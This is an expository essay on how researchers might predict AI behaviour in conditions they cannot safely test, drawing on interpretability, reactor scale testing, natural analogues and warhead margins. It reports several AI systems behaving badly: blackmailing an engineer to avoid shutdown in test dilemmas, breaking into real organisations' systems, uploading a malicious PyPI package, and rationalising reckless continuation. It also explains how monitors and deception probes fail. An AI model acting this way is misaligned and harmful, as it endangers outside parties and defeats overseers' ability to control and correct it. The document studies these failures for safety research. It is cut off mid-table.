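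In a small study published in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) combined description and intervention. They gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. They traced the change to the model's *attention heads*, the components that select which earlier parts of the text to draw on. Internal signals for harm and refusal together turned these heads away from the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal signal raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

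The experiment explains how the model withholds an answer to this kind of question, and the intervention confirms that the refusal signal is part of the cause. Researchers could go further by predicting, for example, that the same signal will appear when the model leaves a fact out of a long report. They would then have to check some reports to test the prediction.

Interventions can also mislead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song at once, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, which makes the region look more essential than it is. In language models, disabling an attention head can also make it look less essential than it is, because later components partly make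 up for the loss. How much they do so varies with the input.

### Predicting which rule a model has learned

The most direct test of prediction used networks far smaller than a language model. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted every training example. One rule accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. The other also requires the brackets to be properly nested, so that each closing bracket matches an earlier opening one. The string `(())` satisfies both rules, and `))` satisfies neither. The training data contained no strings like `))((`, which satisfies only the first rule.

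All the models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings, so an ordinary test could not distinguish them. On unfamiliar strings, most followed one rule or the other, but a few single-layer models accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it accepts half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early in training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on the kind of data they trained on. If so, even a very simple network can retain a shortcut that no test on familiar data would reveal.

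The researchers then looked at the attention heads while the models read familiar strings. In some models, a head behaved differently at points where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. A second experiment gave a similar result with 79 models that turned English statements into questions. The presence of heads that attended to the main verb's auxiliary ("does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait") predicted which models would still move the right word when another auxiliary came first.

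Li and colleagues next tested whether the heads caused the behaviour they predicted, by forcing every head in the bracket models to spread its attention evenly. Some heads had always attended more to the places where the nesting had gone wrong, and models with these heads applied the nesting rule less well after the change. A more common kind of head had switched between those places and the others, depending on how the string ended. This switching was a good sign that a model had learned the rule, but it also interfered with applying the rule, and models with these heads did better once it was removed.

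The same intervention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average. Its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated, at 0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation. An engineer who tested the heads only on familiar strings would have wrongly concluded that they hardly mattered.

The study shows that researchers can sometimes predict a model's future behaviour from its internals. However, Li and colleagues could confirm that the heads were a reliable sign only by testing many models on the unfamiliar strings. Nobody has a collection of models that have been through the critical regime, so researchers would have to argue from the mechanism instead. In this experiment, the natural argument was that heads which track nesting help a model apply the nesting rule, and that was wrong for the most common kind of head.

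### Predicting whether an answer is right

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model with eight billion weights. In one of the paper's five tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier researchers had proposed that the model internally compares the price with each limit separately, and had found which activations store the results.

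Huang and colleagues judge the model's answer to a new prompt by copying the part of that prompt's activations that should hold one of these comparisons into other prompts that the model has answered correctly. If the model is comparing prices properly, its answers to those other prompts should change in a predictable way. The more reliably they change as predicted, the more likely the answer to the new prompt is to be right.

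The researchers compared the copying method with an ordinary probe, trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of a prompt. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On familiar prompts, the probe scored 0.955 and the copying method 0.907. When the researchers changed the format of the currency, the probe fell to 0.627, while the copying method fell only to 0.856. Across all five tasks and ten kinds of change, the copying method scored highest eight times. It did no better than the model's own confidence on familiar questions from a broad multiple-choice exam, where researchers understood only a small part of how the model reached its answers.

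Li and colleagues made good predictions from patterns that did not cause the behaviour, while Huang and colleagues did best with variables that did. These results are compatible because the two studies were predicting different things. A causal variable is good for checking that a known procedure is still running after a superficial change, but a pattern with no causal role can still reveal which procedure a model learned in training.

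The studies also differ in how far ahead their methods can predict behaviour. Li and colleagues needed only the models' activations on familiar data. The copying method uses the activations that the new input produces, so it could serve as an alarm while a system was running but could not forecast what the system would do months later. It also depends on knowing the correct procedure for the task. Researchers can write down how to compare two prices, but they have no such procedure for responding well to an opportunity to seize power.

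*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) takes up a similar question for much stronger reasoning models, through a competition based on olympiad mathematics. Contestants receive a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of alteration, such as giving a triangle different side lengths. They must use the model's internals to judge whether it would still solve the altered versions. In the organisers' trial on an eight-billion-weight reasoning model, a probe was right 58 per cent of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The uncertainties were 7.5 and 10 percentage points respectively, so the probe was barely better than chance. These methods were starting points for contestants to improve on, but the results suggest that success on brackets and prices does not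 carry over easily to long chains of reasoning.

### What would make a finding a law

To serve as a law of mechanism, any of these findings would need a stated range of inputs and models for which it holds. It would also have to hold in models other than the ones where researchers found it, and still hold after further training. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

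Scope is difficult because two explanations of an internal signal may fit all the available data. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model with training data in which every doctor is male and no other men appear. Researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose masculine words. It might respond to doctors or to men, and no amount of similar data would show which. Similarly, a signal that appears whenever a model declines to do harm might mean that the model is unwilling to do harm or that it expects to be caught. If the model would be caught in every safe test, the two always occur together in testing, and one would occur without the other only in the critical regime.

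Researchers have often discovered the limits of a finding only when it failed. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that others had identified in a model given chat-formatted text, but that did not carry over when the same model was given ordinary web pages. The two main prediction studies are clearer about their limits. Li and colleagues built their data so that exactly two rules would fit, and Huang and colleagues changed only details that should not affect the right answer. Neither study covers changes in what the model could gain by behaving differently.

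There is better evidence about success across models. In the bracket experiment, the link with attention patterns held across networks with different starting weights and with either two or three layers, although it was a strong tendency with exceptions. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a network's procedure stayed fairly consistent across tasks and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. A law would therefore probably have to describe procedures, because a claim about a particular attention head would no longer apply once the developer trained another model.

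The studies that Hu and colleagues cite also found that procedures were fairly stable during training. But ordinary training does not target the internal signals that researchers rely on. A developer might include a deception signal in the reward and train the model until the signal disappeared. The model might then have stopped deceiving people, or learned to do so without producing the signal. In a companion post to its statement of research strategy, Google DeepMind's interpretability team warns that methods that use a model's internals to influence training will break under enough pressure from training. A law would have to include how much further training it could withstand, and of what kind.

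### How much researchers expect to understand

The most ambitious programme in interpretability aims to reverse-engineer whole networks, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a finished application. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the hope was to understand a model so completely that researchers could say for certain it contained no deception. Such an understanding would come close to supplying a law for that model, because researchers could reason about whole classes of situations without knowing the exact inputs in advance.

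Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has moved away from this aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, explains that it was disappointed by progress, including its own. The team had spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Activations reconstructed from these features contain errors that show no sign of going away. The team had also predicted that probes built from the features would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not.

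Meanwhile, a much simpler method had proved useful. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the company's existing alignment tests, largely because the model had become so good at recognising them. When researchers steered it away from recognising tests, using a direction they had found from a single pair of prompts, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. They did this with very little understanding of how the model worked internally. Nanda's team now recommends choosing tasks where researchers can measure success on current models, and trying the simplest methods first.

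Google DeepMind's team considers interpretability good at producing insights but weak at being complete or precise. The team therefore prefers gathering evidence about particular incidents, such as whether a model that inserted a security flaw was scheming or confused, to trying to prove that a model is aligned. This approach has already helped with safety, and evidence of scheming in one incident can justify stopping a system. But deciding that a system is safe to give real power requires evidence that it would not scheme in any situation it is likely to meet. The critical regime most requires this kind of evidence, which the approach does not try to provide.

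*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the measurements replace understanding as the goal. Researchers then keep interpretability methods because they beat simpler ones on some task, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. That is a real danger, but measurement need not conflict with understanding. Nanda and colleagues allow the task to be a falsifiable prediction about a model's behaviour. A score for predicting responses to unfamiliar inputs would measure the kind of understanding that extrapolation needs.

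Sceptics of the ambitious programme doubt that any description of a large network could be both accurate and short enough for a person to follow. The network's behaviour may depend on millions of small, overlapping regularities, many of which any readable summary would leave out. The persistent errors of sparse autoencoders are consistent with this. The grokking network that Nanda and colleagues analysed did follow a neat procedure, but it was tiny and did only arithmetic, so it provides little evidence about whether a language model would have a similarly short description. A summary that leaves out the rarest regularities may be good enough for everyday purposes, but behaviour in the critical regime could depend on them.

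The ambitious programme still has supporters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among six current approaches to interpretability. Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued in a 2026 essay that networks may be easier to read than most researchers think. The essay drew both praise and scepticism. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

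Simon and colleagues' comparison with biology offers a middle position. Biologists can predict that a drug which blocks a certain enzyme will kill bacteria that depend on it, without deriving this from the physics of atoms. They still have to test the drug on each species, because some bacteria have another way to do what the enzyme does. If interpretability develops like biology, it may produce many reliable generalisations with exceptions that only experiments reveal. A physics of learning might eventually explain when to expect the exceptions. Until then, these generalisations would be least reliable in conditions where nobody can run the experiments.

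### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has also turned to nearer-term problems. For years it mainly pursued a full account of how neural networks work. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

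Models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Reading a model's internals may then be the only way to notice some kinds of misbehaviour, and the tools for doing so are improving. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described in *Circuits Updates* a more reliable way to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The team also needs to find out what led models to act as they did in real incidents, including cyberattacks by Claude models on outside systems.

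Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If good conduct reliably carried over from training to every other situation, developers would have much less need to know the mechanism, just as a builder can rely on steel that has always held without knowing its crystal structure.

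Some evidence is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to counter ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But public benchmarks already measured these problems, and every check took place in conditions that were safe to test. The results make it more plausible that the effects of training can carry over between such conditions, but they don't show which internal change was responsible or where the effects would stop carrying over.

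### Trusting a deception detector on a stronger model

Suppose researchers build a probe that detects deception in a current model. In tests it flags 95 per cent of the model's lies and only 1 per cent of its honest statements. The developer wants to rely on it for a much stronger model that will have real opportunities to do harm. For the probe's silence to be reassuring, all of the following would have to be true:

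1. The lies in the tests were real ones. The model must have known the truth and meant to mislead someone, as opposed to being confused or playing a part. Google DeepMind's team reports significant conceptual problems with simple approaches to detecting deception.
2. The probe responds to deception and not to something that accompanied it. If researchers collected the lies by telling the model to lie, the probe may only detect that the model is following such an instruction. Google DeepMind's team also warns of a detector that does well on a benchmark by catching explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", and then misses strategic deception.
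3. The stronger model has an equivalent signal. Its activations will be arranged differently, so the researchers will probably have to fit the probe again. This requires a fresh set of known lies, from a model that may be better at hiding them.
4. Later training has not separated the signal from the behaviour. The developer would have to avoid rewarding the model for keeping the probe silent, even indirectly, and check the probe again after each round of training.
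5. The signal also appears when the model lies for the sake of a real chance at power. That lie might involve different internal processes from the smaller ones in the tests, or the model might have found a way to deceive people that does not produce the signal.

Someone who was 90 per cent confident of each of the five steps, given that the earlier ones held, would be only 59 per cent confident (0.9⁵) that the probe would work when it mattered.

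Even so, an alarm from the probe would be useful, because people could stop the model and investigate. The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret, since a model that never lies would look the same as one whose lies the probe can't detect. Researchers can reduce many of these doubts by experimenting on models they can safely run. For example, they could tempt a model with larger and larger simulated rewards and see whether the probe begins to miss its lies.

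## Testing parts, scaled-down wholes and natural analogues

Researchers who cannot test a system in the conditions that matter can test its parts separately, build a smaller version of the whole, or study something that has already been through similar conditions. Nuclear engineers have relied on the first two methods for decades because they cannot safely break the main cooling pipe of a working power station to see whether the fuel melts.

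### How engineers predict a reactor accident

The most common type of nuclear reactor heats water under such high pressure that it stays liquid. If a large pipe breaks, the pressure collapses, much of the water turns to steam, and the fuel overheats until emergency pumps cover it with cold water. Engineers want to predict how hot the *cladding*, the metal tube around the fuel, will get before that happens.

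Engineers start with a table in which specialists list the physical processes in an accident and rank each by its effect on the outcome and by how well it is understood (Bhowmik, Sabharwall and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling methodologies and similarity analysis for thermal hydraulics test facility development*). If existing data are not good enough for the processes that matter, the engineers run experiments.

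A *separate-effects test* isolates one process. Engineers might heat a bundle of rods electrically to measure how well a mixture of steam and water cools them. An *integral test* runs the whole accident in a scaled-down plant, where the processes affect one another. Engineers usually cannot apply its results directly to a full-sized plant. Mascari, D'Auria and colleagues (2023) explain in *OECD/NEA/CSNI state-of-the-art report on scaling* that engineers use both kinds of test to develop and check a computer code, which then calculates the accident at full size.

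Most integral test facilities use electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. The notable exception was the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho, a working 50-megawatt reactor. It had one-sixtieth the volume and half the height of a commercial reactor, according to data from the OECD NEA, an international nuclear agency. According to the conference paper *Loss-of-fluid test (LOFT) facility*, LOFT's designers wanted the main phenomena of a real accident to occur in the same order and with roughly the same timing and strength.

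*Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) reports that in the first nuclear tests at LOFT, the cladding cooled sharply while the pressure was still falling, which removed much of the heat stored in the fuel. Nobody had observed this before, and the computer codes of the time could not calculate it accurately. The cooling might have been an artefact of the temperature sensors, which were on the outside of the cladding and could have acted as cooling fins. Separate-effects tests elsewhere showed that the sensors did lower the peak temperature, but that the sudden cooling was real.

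The cause was an interaction between the pumps and the flow of water out of the break, so a test of the fuel rods alone would not have revealed it. The researchers then designed tests to prevent the early cooling by cutting power to the pumps at once and disconnecting the flywheels that would have kept them turning. In one of these tests, according to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the cladding reached about 800°C after 28.5 seconds, and emergency water had cooled it by 65 seconds. The cladding still stayed well below the legal limit. Leach and Linebarger calculated in *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* that the early cooling would probably occur in a large commercial reactor too. This interaction made the accident milder than the codes had predicted, but an unknown interaction could equally have made it worse.

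### What a scale model preserves

A smaller version of a system is informative only if the right things stay in proportion. Engineers check this with dimensionless numbers, ratios whose units cancel out. One of the oldest comes from shipbuilding. The Froude number compares a ship's inertia with the pull of gravity on the water, and it governs the waves the ship makes:

Fn = V / √(gL)

V is the ship's speed, L its length and g the acceleration due to gravity. A ship 100 metres long travelling at 10 metres per second has a Froude number of 0.32. A four-metre model has the same number at two metres per second and makes the same pattern of waves at one twenty-fifth of the size.

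The match lets engineers work out the ship's wave drag from the model's, using a method described in teaching notes from Purdue University. Suppose they tow the model and measure a total drag of 16 newtons. They calculate the part due to friction, say 6 newtons, and subtract it, which leaves 10 newtons of wave drag. At equal Froude numbers, wave drag grows with the cube of the length, so the ship, at 25 times the model's length, has a wave drag of 10 × 25³, or about 156,000 newtons. The engineers then add the ship's own friction to get its total drag.

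They have to calculate friction separately because it depends on a different ratio, the Reynolds number, VL/ν, where ν measures the water's resistance to flow. To match the ship's Reynolds number, the model would have to travel at 250 metres per second. *Scale effects and full scale ship hydrodynamics* (2022) confirms that a scaled-down hull cannot match both numbers. The method still works because engineers know which number each kind of drag depends on. William Froude also checked it at full size by towing a naval vessel, the Greyhound. Its resistance agreed very closely with his estimate from a small model, according to Scientific American's *Simple Explanation of Model Basin Methods*.

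Several reactor test facilities keep the Froude number in their horizontal pipes the same as in the full-size reactor, where it helps determine whether steam and water separate into layers. Other quantities then go out of proportion. A pipe of half the diameter has twice as much wall for each litre of water, so a small facility loses heat too quickly and its hot metal gives too much heat back to the water. Engineers call this mismatch a *scaling distortion* and partly correct for it with insulation and heating coils. Mascari and colleagues report that specialists still disagree about how much distortion is acceptable.

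Some distortions appear only when engineers build something bigger. Emergency water has to run down a narrow gap inside the reactor vessel to reach the core, and steam rushing up the gap may carry it out through the break. Researchers had studied this extensively in small facilities, but the NRC (1990) considered it significantly uncertain whether the results applied to a full-sized reactor. Engineers resolved the question by building that part of the reactor at full size, without nuclear fuel. The water fell as a column in the full-sized vessel, whereas in small vessels it had come down as a film and in slugs. Mascari and colleagues conclude that the pattern of flow can change with size in ways that no extrapolation would predict.

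### Dividing up AI behaviour

A few researchers have adapted risk methods from nuclear power and aviation to AI, though Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, consider such work limited so far. A ranking table for an AI catastrophe might begin with four parts:

| Part | Question | Possible separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Could the model cause the harm if it tried? | Ask it to break into a simulated network |
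| Propensity | Would it try? | Give it a tempting but harmful shortcut |
| Opportunity | Will it have the access it needs? | Check its permissions and try to get round them |
| Persistence | Will the other answers still hold after more training? | Train it further and repeat the tests |

If these parts were independent, developers could measure each one and multiply the results. Suppose a model would succeed in 10 per cent of its opportunities if it tried, and that it tries in 1 per cent. Multiplying gives harm in 0.1 per cent of opportunities. But a model that can judge its chances may try only when it would succeed. It would then cause harm in 1 per cent of opportunities, ten times the estimate, even though both measurements were correct.

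The other parts also affect one another. A more capable model is better at recognising tests, which can spoil measurements of its propensity. A model good at hacking can create opportunities that its permissions were meant to rule out. Training for a narrow skill can change propensity, as emergent misalignment shows. Separate tests of an AI system are therefore useful mainly for finding mechanisms, and developers need integral tests to learn how those mechanisms combine.

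Putting an agent to work in a simulated company, with tools, colleagues and a monitoring system, is an integral test of this kind. Its main distortion is that nothing real is at stake. Engineers can calculate how much extra heat a thin pipe loses, but there is no equivalent calculation for how much a model's behaviour changes because it suspects the company is invented.

It is also doubtful whether a small model is a scale model of a large one. Researchers would need an equivalent of the Froude number, a quantity they could match between the two models so that a known rule would predict the large model's behaviour from the small one's. The μP rules come closest, but they carry over the learning rate, which is a training setting, rather than behaviour. Models with equal pretraining loss have roughly equal capability on many tasks, but nobody has found a matching quantity for propensity, meaning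 what a model tends to do. A model that has just become able to recognise a test may behave as differently from its predecessors as the water did in the full-sized vessel.

Reactor engineers look for effects of scale by staging the same accident in test facilities of different sizes. AI developers could similarly train models of several sizes on the same data with the same methods, then compare their propensities. But Mascari and colleagues warn that agreement between facilities does not guarantee the same result in a larger one. Reactor engineers can also build and test a full-size component of the real plant, but AI developers cannot test part of a model that does not exist yet.

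Researchers can also train a model to have a particular bad trait and study what the trait does. This is the nearest thing in AI to a separate-effects test. Anthropic did this with reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. It simulated a simplified version of an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. None of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed tasks did so in 38 per cent of runs.

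This shows that training on reward hacking can lead to such an attack, and that the simulation can detect a model willing to make one. It does not show how often ordinary training produces this willingness, or whether it would look the same if it arose by accident. Reactor tests that use electric heater rods in place of nuclear fuel have a similar problem, because the rods store much less heat. Operators compensate by adjusting the power, using measurements of real fuel. But researchers who train a model to scheme have no confirmed example of a naturally scheming model to compare it with.

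### Evidence on the gap between part and whole

An experiment at Anthropic shows how far a test score can diverge from broader behaviour. Models from the Claude 4 family sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4.

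The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in dilemmas much like those in the tests. The rate of misbehaviour on three such tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, and to about 1 per cent when they used nearly three times as much of this material.

They then tried examples that did not resemble the test. A person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, so the AI had no tempting action to take. With 3 million *tokens* (fragments of text), these examples improved the test result as much as the earlier method had with about 85 million. The quality of the advice mattered greatly. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate was 19 per cent instead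 of about 1.

The two methods differed more in separate automated audits for many kinds of misconduct. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in these audits, whereas the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on artificial dilemmas, showed the same pattern. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on cases like the test is risky, because it removes little of the misalignment and leaves developers with one less way to detect it.

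Broader training can therefore carry over to situations that look quite different, which is encouraging for extrapolation. In one test, the improvement also persisted through further training. The researchers trained a smaller model on documents about Claude's principles, and it kept its advantage after reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning tasks were meant to teach harmlessness, so the result is weak evidence about whether the improvement would survive training for other skills. The researchers also lack systematic evidence about how the methods work at different model sizes, and they cannot fully explain why the methods work.

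### What makes a natural analogue informative

Some predictions concern timescales or sizes that no experiment can reproduce. A *natural analogue* is a system that has already gone through conditions like those in question, though nobody built it as an experiment.

About two billion years ago, groundwater seeped into rich uranium ore at Oklo, in what is now Gabon, and started a nuclear chain reaction that continued on and off for several hundred thousand years. It produced the same kinds of waste as a power station. Geologists have found that the plutonium hardly moved before it decayed, while much of the caesium and the gases escaped. No laboratory experiment could track plutonium in rock for so long. But Oklo's rock differs from that of a planned repository, and geologists could discover the site only because the ore had survived. A similar deposit that water dissolved and carried away,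 along with its waste, might have left no trace.

Climate scientists use past climates in the same way. During the last ice age, the air held much less carbon dioxide, and the world was roughly 6°C colder than before industrialisation. One climate model, CESM2, predicts unusually strong warming as carbon dioxide rises. When scientists used it to simulate the ice age, the simulated world was about 11°C colder than before industrialisation, which suggested that something in the model, probably its treatment of clouds, was too sensitive.

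Precariously balanced rocks limit how strongly the ground could have shaken in past earthquakes. Geologists estimate how long a boulder has stood on its narrow base and how much shaking would topple it. If a hazard model implies that such shaking occurs once every 1,000 years on average, a rock had only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of standing for 10,000 years, so the model is probably wrong. If the model implies once every 5,000 years, the chance is about 14 per cent, and one standing rock is only weak evidence against it. Geologists also have to allow for how they chose the rock, because rocks that fell no longer attract attention.

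An analogue is informative if it went through the conditions in question, if the same mechanism operated, and if its record is good enough to show that a prediction was wrong. Researchers also need to know how they found the case and in which direction its differences from the target would bias the result.

### Human evolution and powerful institutions

Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but it produced people who want food, status and affection, and who use contraception when they can. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* treats this as evidence that optimising for a goal need not produce a mind that has that goal. The case has strengths as an analogue, since humans did acquire powers far beyond those of their ancestors, and they could have contradicted the argument by using technology to have as many children as possible.

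The analogy between evolution and AI training is weakest in its mechanism. Selection changes genes, which shape a brain only indirectly, whereas training adjusts a network's weights directly. Nobody inspected early humans or corrected their aims as they evolved, as developers can try to do with an AI during training. Human evolution is also a single case, so it can show that aims can diverge from what was selected for, but not how likely this is in AI.

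History has many more examples of agents who became stronger than the people they served. Rome's Praetorian Guard existed to protect the emperor, but in AD 193 its soldiers murdered one and auctioned the throne. Britain's East India Company began as a trading firm and came to rule much of India with its own army. These agents had a real chance to take power, which no AI test can safely offer.

Most modern armies could overthrow their governments but do not, and historians remember the seizures of power better than the occasions when nothing happened. Carefully comparing the two could suggest which arrangements help prevent coups, such as dividing command between rival forces. The comparison would be less useful for predicting what a model would do, because soldiers have families among the population, differ from one another and can refuse orders, while thousands of copies of one model might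 all make the same choice.

### The 2026 incidents

Accidents with AI systems are the closest analogues, because they involve the mechanism researchers want to understand. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In each case the model was doing a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

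Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. An internal research model broke into another organisation's system but stopped when it realised the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible, tried to give up, found that the command for giving up did not work, and eventually broke into someone else's machine.

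At first Anthropic thought the models had simply believed they were in a simulation, because they wrote this in their reasoning. In a fuller assessment in September, it found two kinds of misalignment: the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic reached this view partly by rerunning the models from points in the original records with the evidence changed. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, it acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

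For Opus 4.7, the important variable was instead whether it thought it had permission. It engaged with the real company's website in about 69 per cent of unaltered reruns, and in 67 per cent when the researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and a forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero. Rerunning an accident this way can reveal why it happened, but the two models responded to different variables, so it is risky to apply a lesson from one model to another.

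The incidents also exposed interactions that separate tests had missed. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It later checked whether one of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it also treated the model's claims about being in a simulation as true. When given the actions without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent.

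Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. This is an example of scaling distortion, because the simulation may have caused the behaviour it was meant to measure. The automated tester was also trying to provoke misconduct, so these rates do not estimate how often misconduct would happen in ordinary use.

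The incidents have a great advantage over simulations as analogues for the critical regime because the systems and the harm were real. After its first search of about 141,000 records missed one incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million and found no others as serious. But the models were doing tasks they had been given, and Anthropic found no sign that they had wider goals, worked together or tried to hide what they did. The incidents are therefore good evidence about recklessness and about how tests and monitors fail, but they provide little evidence about what a model would do if it recognised a real chance to take power.

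Long periods without an incident are also field evidence. In its review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misalignment was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are evidence against failures that ordinary use would trigger often, but they provide almost no evidence about a failure that requires an opportunity no user gave the model. Similarly, a rock that has never been shaken hard provides little evidence of how much shaking it could withstand.

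## Safety margins between measured capability and danger

Engineers who cannot test a structure until it breaks try to keep its load well below the breaking point. A *margin* is the distance between a measured quantity and the value at which failure or danger begins. American weapons scientists use margins to judge warheads they are not allowed to detonate, and AI developers use the idea more loosely when they decide how capable a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards.

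### Margins in nuclear warheads

A modern warhead explodes in two stages. The primary, which contains the plutonium pit, has to release enough energy to set off the secondary. If the primary's yield falls below a certain minimum, the secondary's output drops steeply. Scientists estimate both the yield and the minimum, then check whether the distance between them is larger than their likely errors. The method is called Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties, and in its simplest form it needs two sums:

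M = V − T

U = U₁ + U₂

V is the best estimate of the lowest yield the primary should produce in normal operation, and T is the best estimate of the minimum it needs. U₁ is how far the real yield might fall below V, and U₂ is how far the real minimum might rise above T. Suppose V is 10 and T is 7, in arbitrary units, and each could be wrong by 1. The margin M is 3, the uncertainty U is 2, and M/U is 1.5. Even if both errors went the wrong way, a yield of 9 would exceed a minimum of 8. If each estimate could be wrong by 2, M/U would be 0.75 and the warhead might fail.

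Goodwin and Juzaitis (2006), in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, set out the method for the Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories, where they were associate directors. They required the ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U) to be significantly above 1 for every critical characteristic of a warhead. Experts decide what to check by drawing up a "watch list" of credible ways the warhead could fail. Goodwin and Juzaitis wrote that the most daunting failures are those nobody yet knows about and that, judging by history, the stockpile would produce a major surprise every few years.

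The National Academies committee that reviewed the method in 2009 called it sound and valuable, and thought the ratio was most useful for monitoring a weapon over time. For example, designers can track M/U as the gas in a warhead's bottle ages, and replace the bottle before the ratio gets too low.

The committee was more critical of what the laboratories inferred from a single ratio. Treating T + U₂ as the highest possible minimum assumes that larger errors never occur, but the distribution of errors may have a long tail. U also includes only errors that someone has estimated, so it misses any process absent from the simulation codes. The laboratories had not agreed whether U meant one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) or two. If errors follow a normal distribution, the real minimum has a 16 per cent chance of exceeding T + U₂ when U is one standard deviation and about a 2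 per cent chance when it is two. The laboratories wanted a ratio well above 1 because they knew their values of U were imprecise.

### Reversing the margin for AI

A model's dangerous capabilities have to stay below a threshold, at least until adequate safeguards are ready, so the margin is T − V, where T is the level at which danger begins and V is the model's measured capability. The subtraction is reversed for a warhead, because its yield has to stay above a threshold.

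In a hypothetical example, the estimated threshold for danger is 180 on a capability scale, and a developer's best model scores 165. The model's real capability might be 6 points higher than measured, and the real threshold might be 5 points lower than estimated. The margin (M) is therefore 15 points, the total uncertainty (U) is 11, and M/U is about 1.4. The developer's best models then improve by 14 points a year. The last two columns of the table assume independent, normally distributed errors.

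| Months from now | Score | Margin | M/U | Chance of being past the threshold if 6 and 5 are one standard deviation | Chance if they are two |
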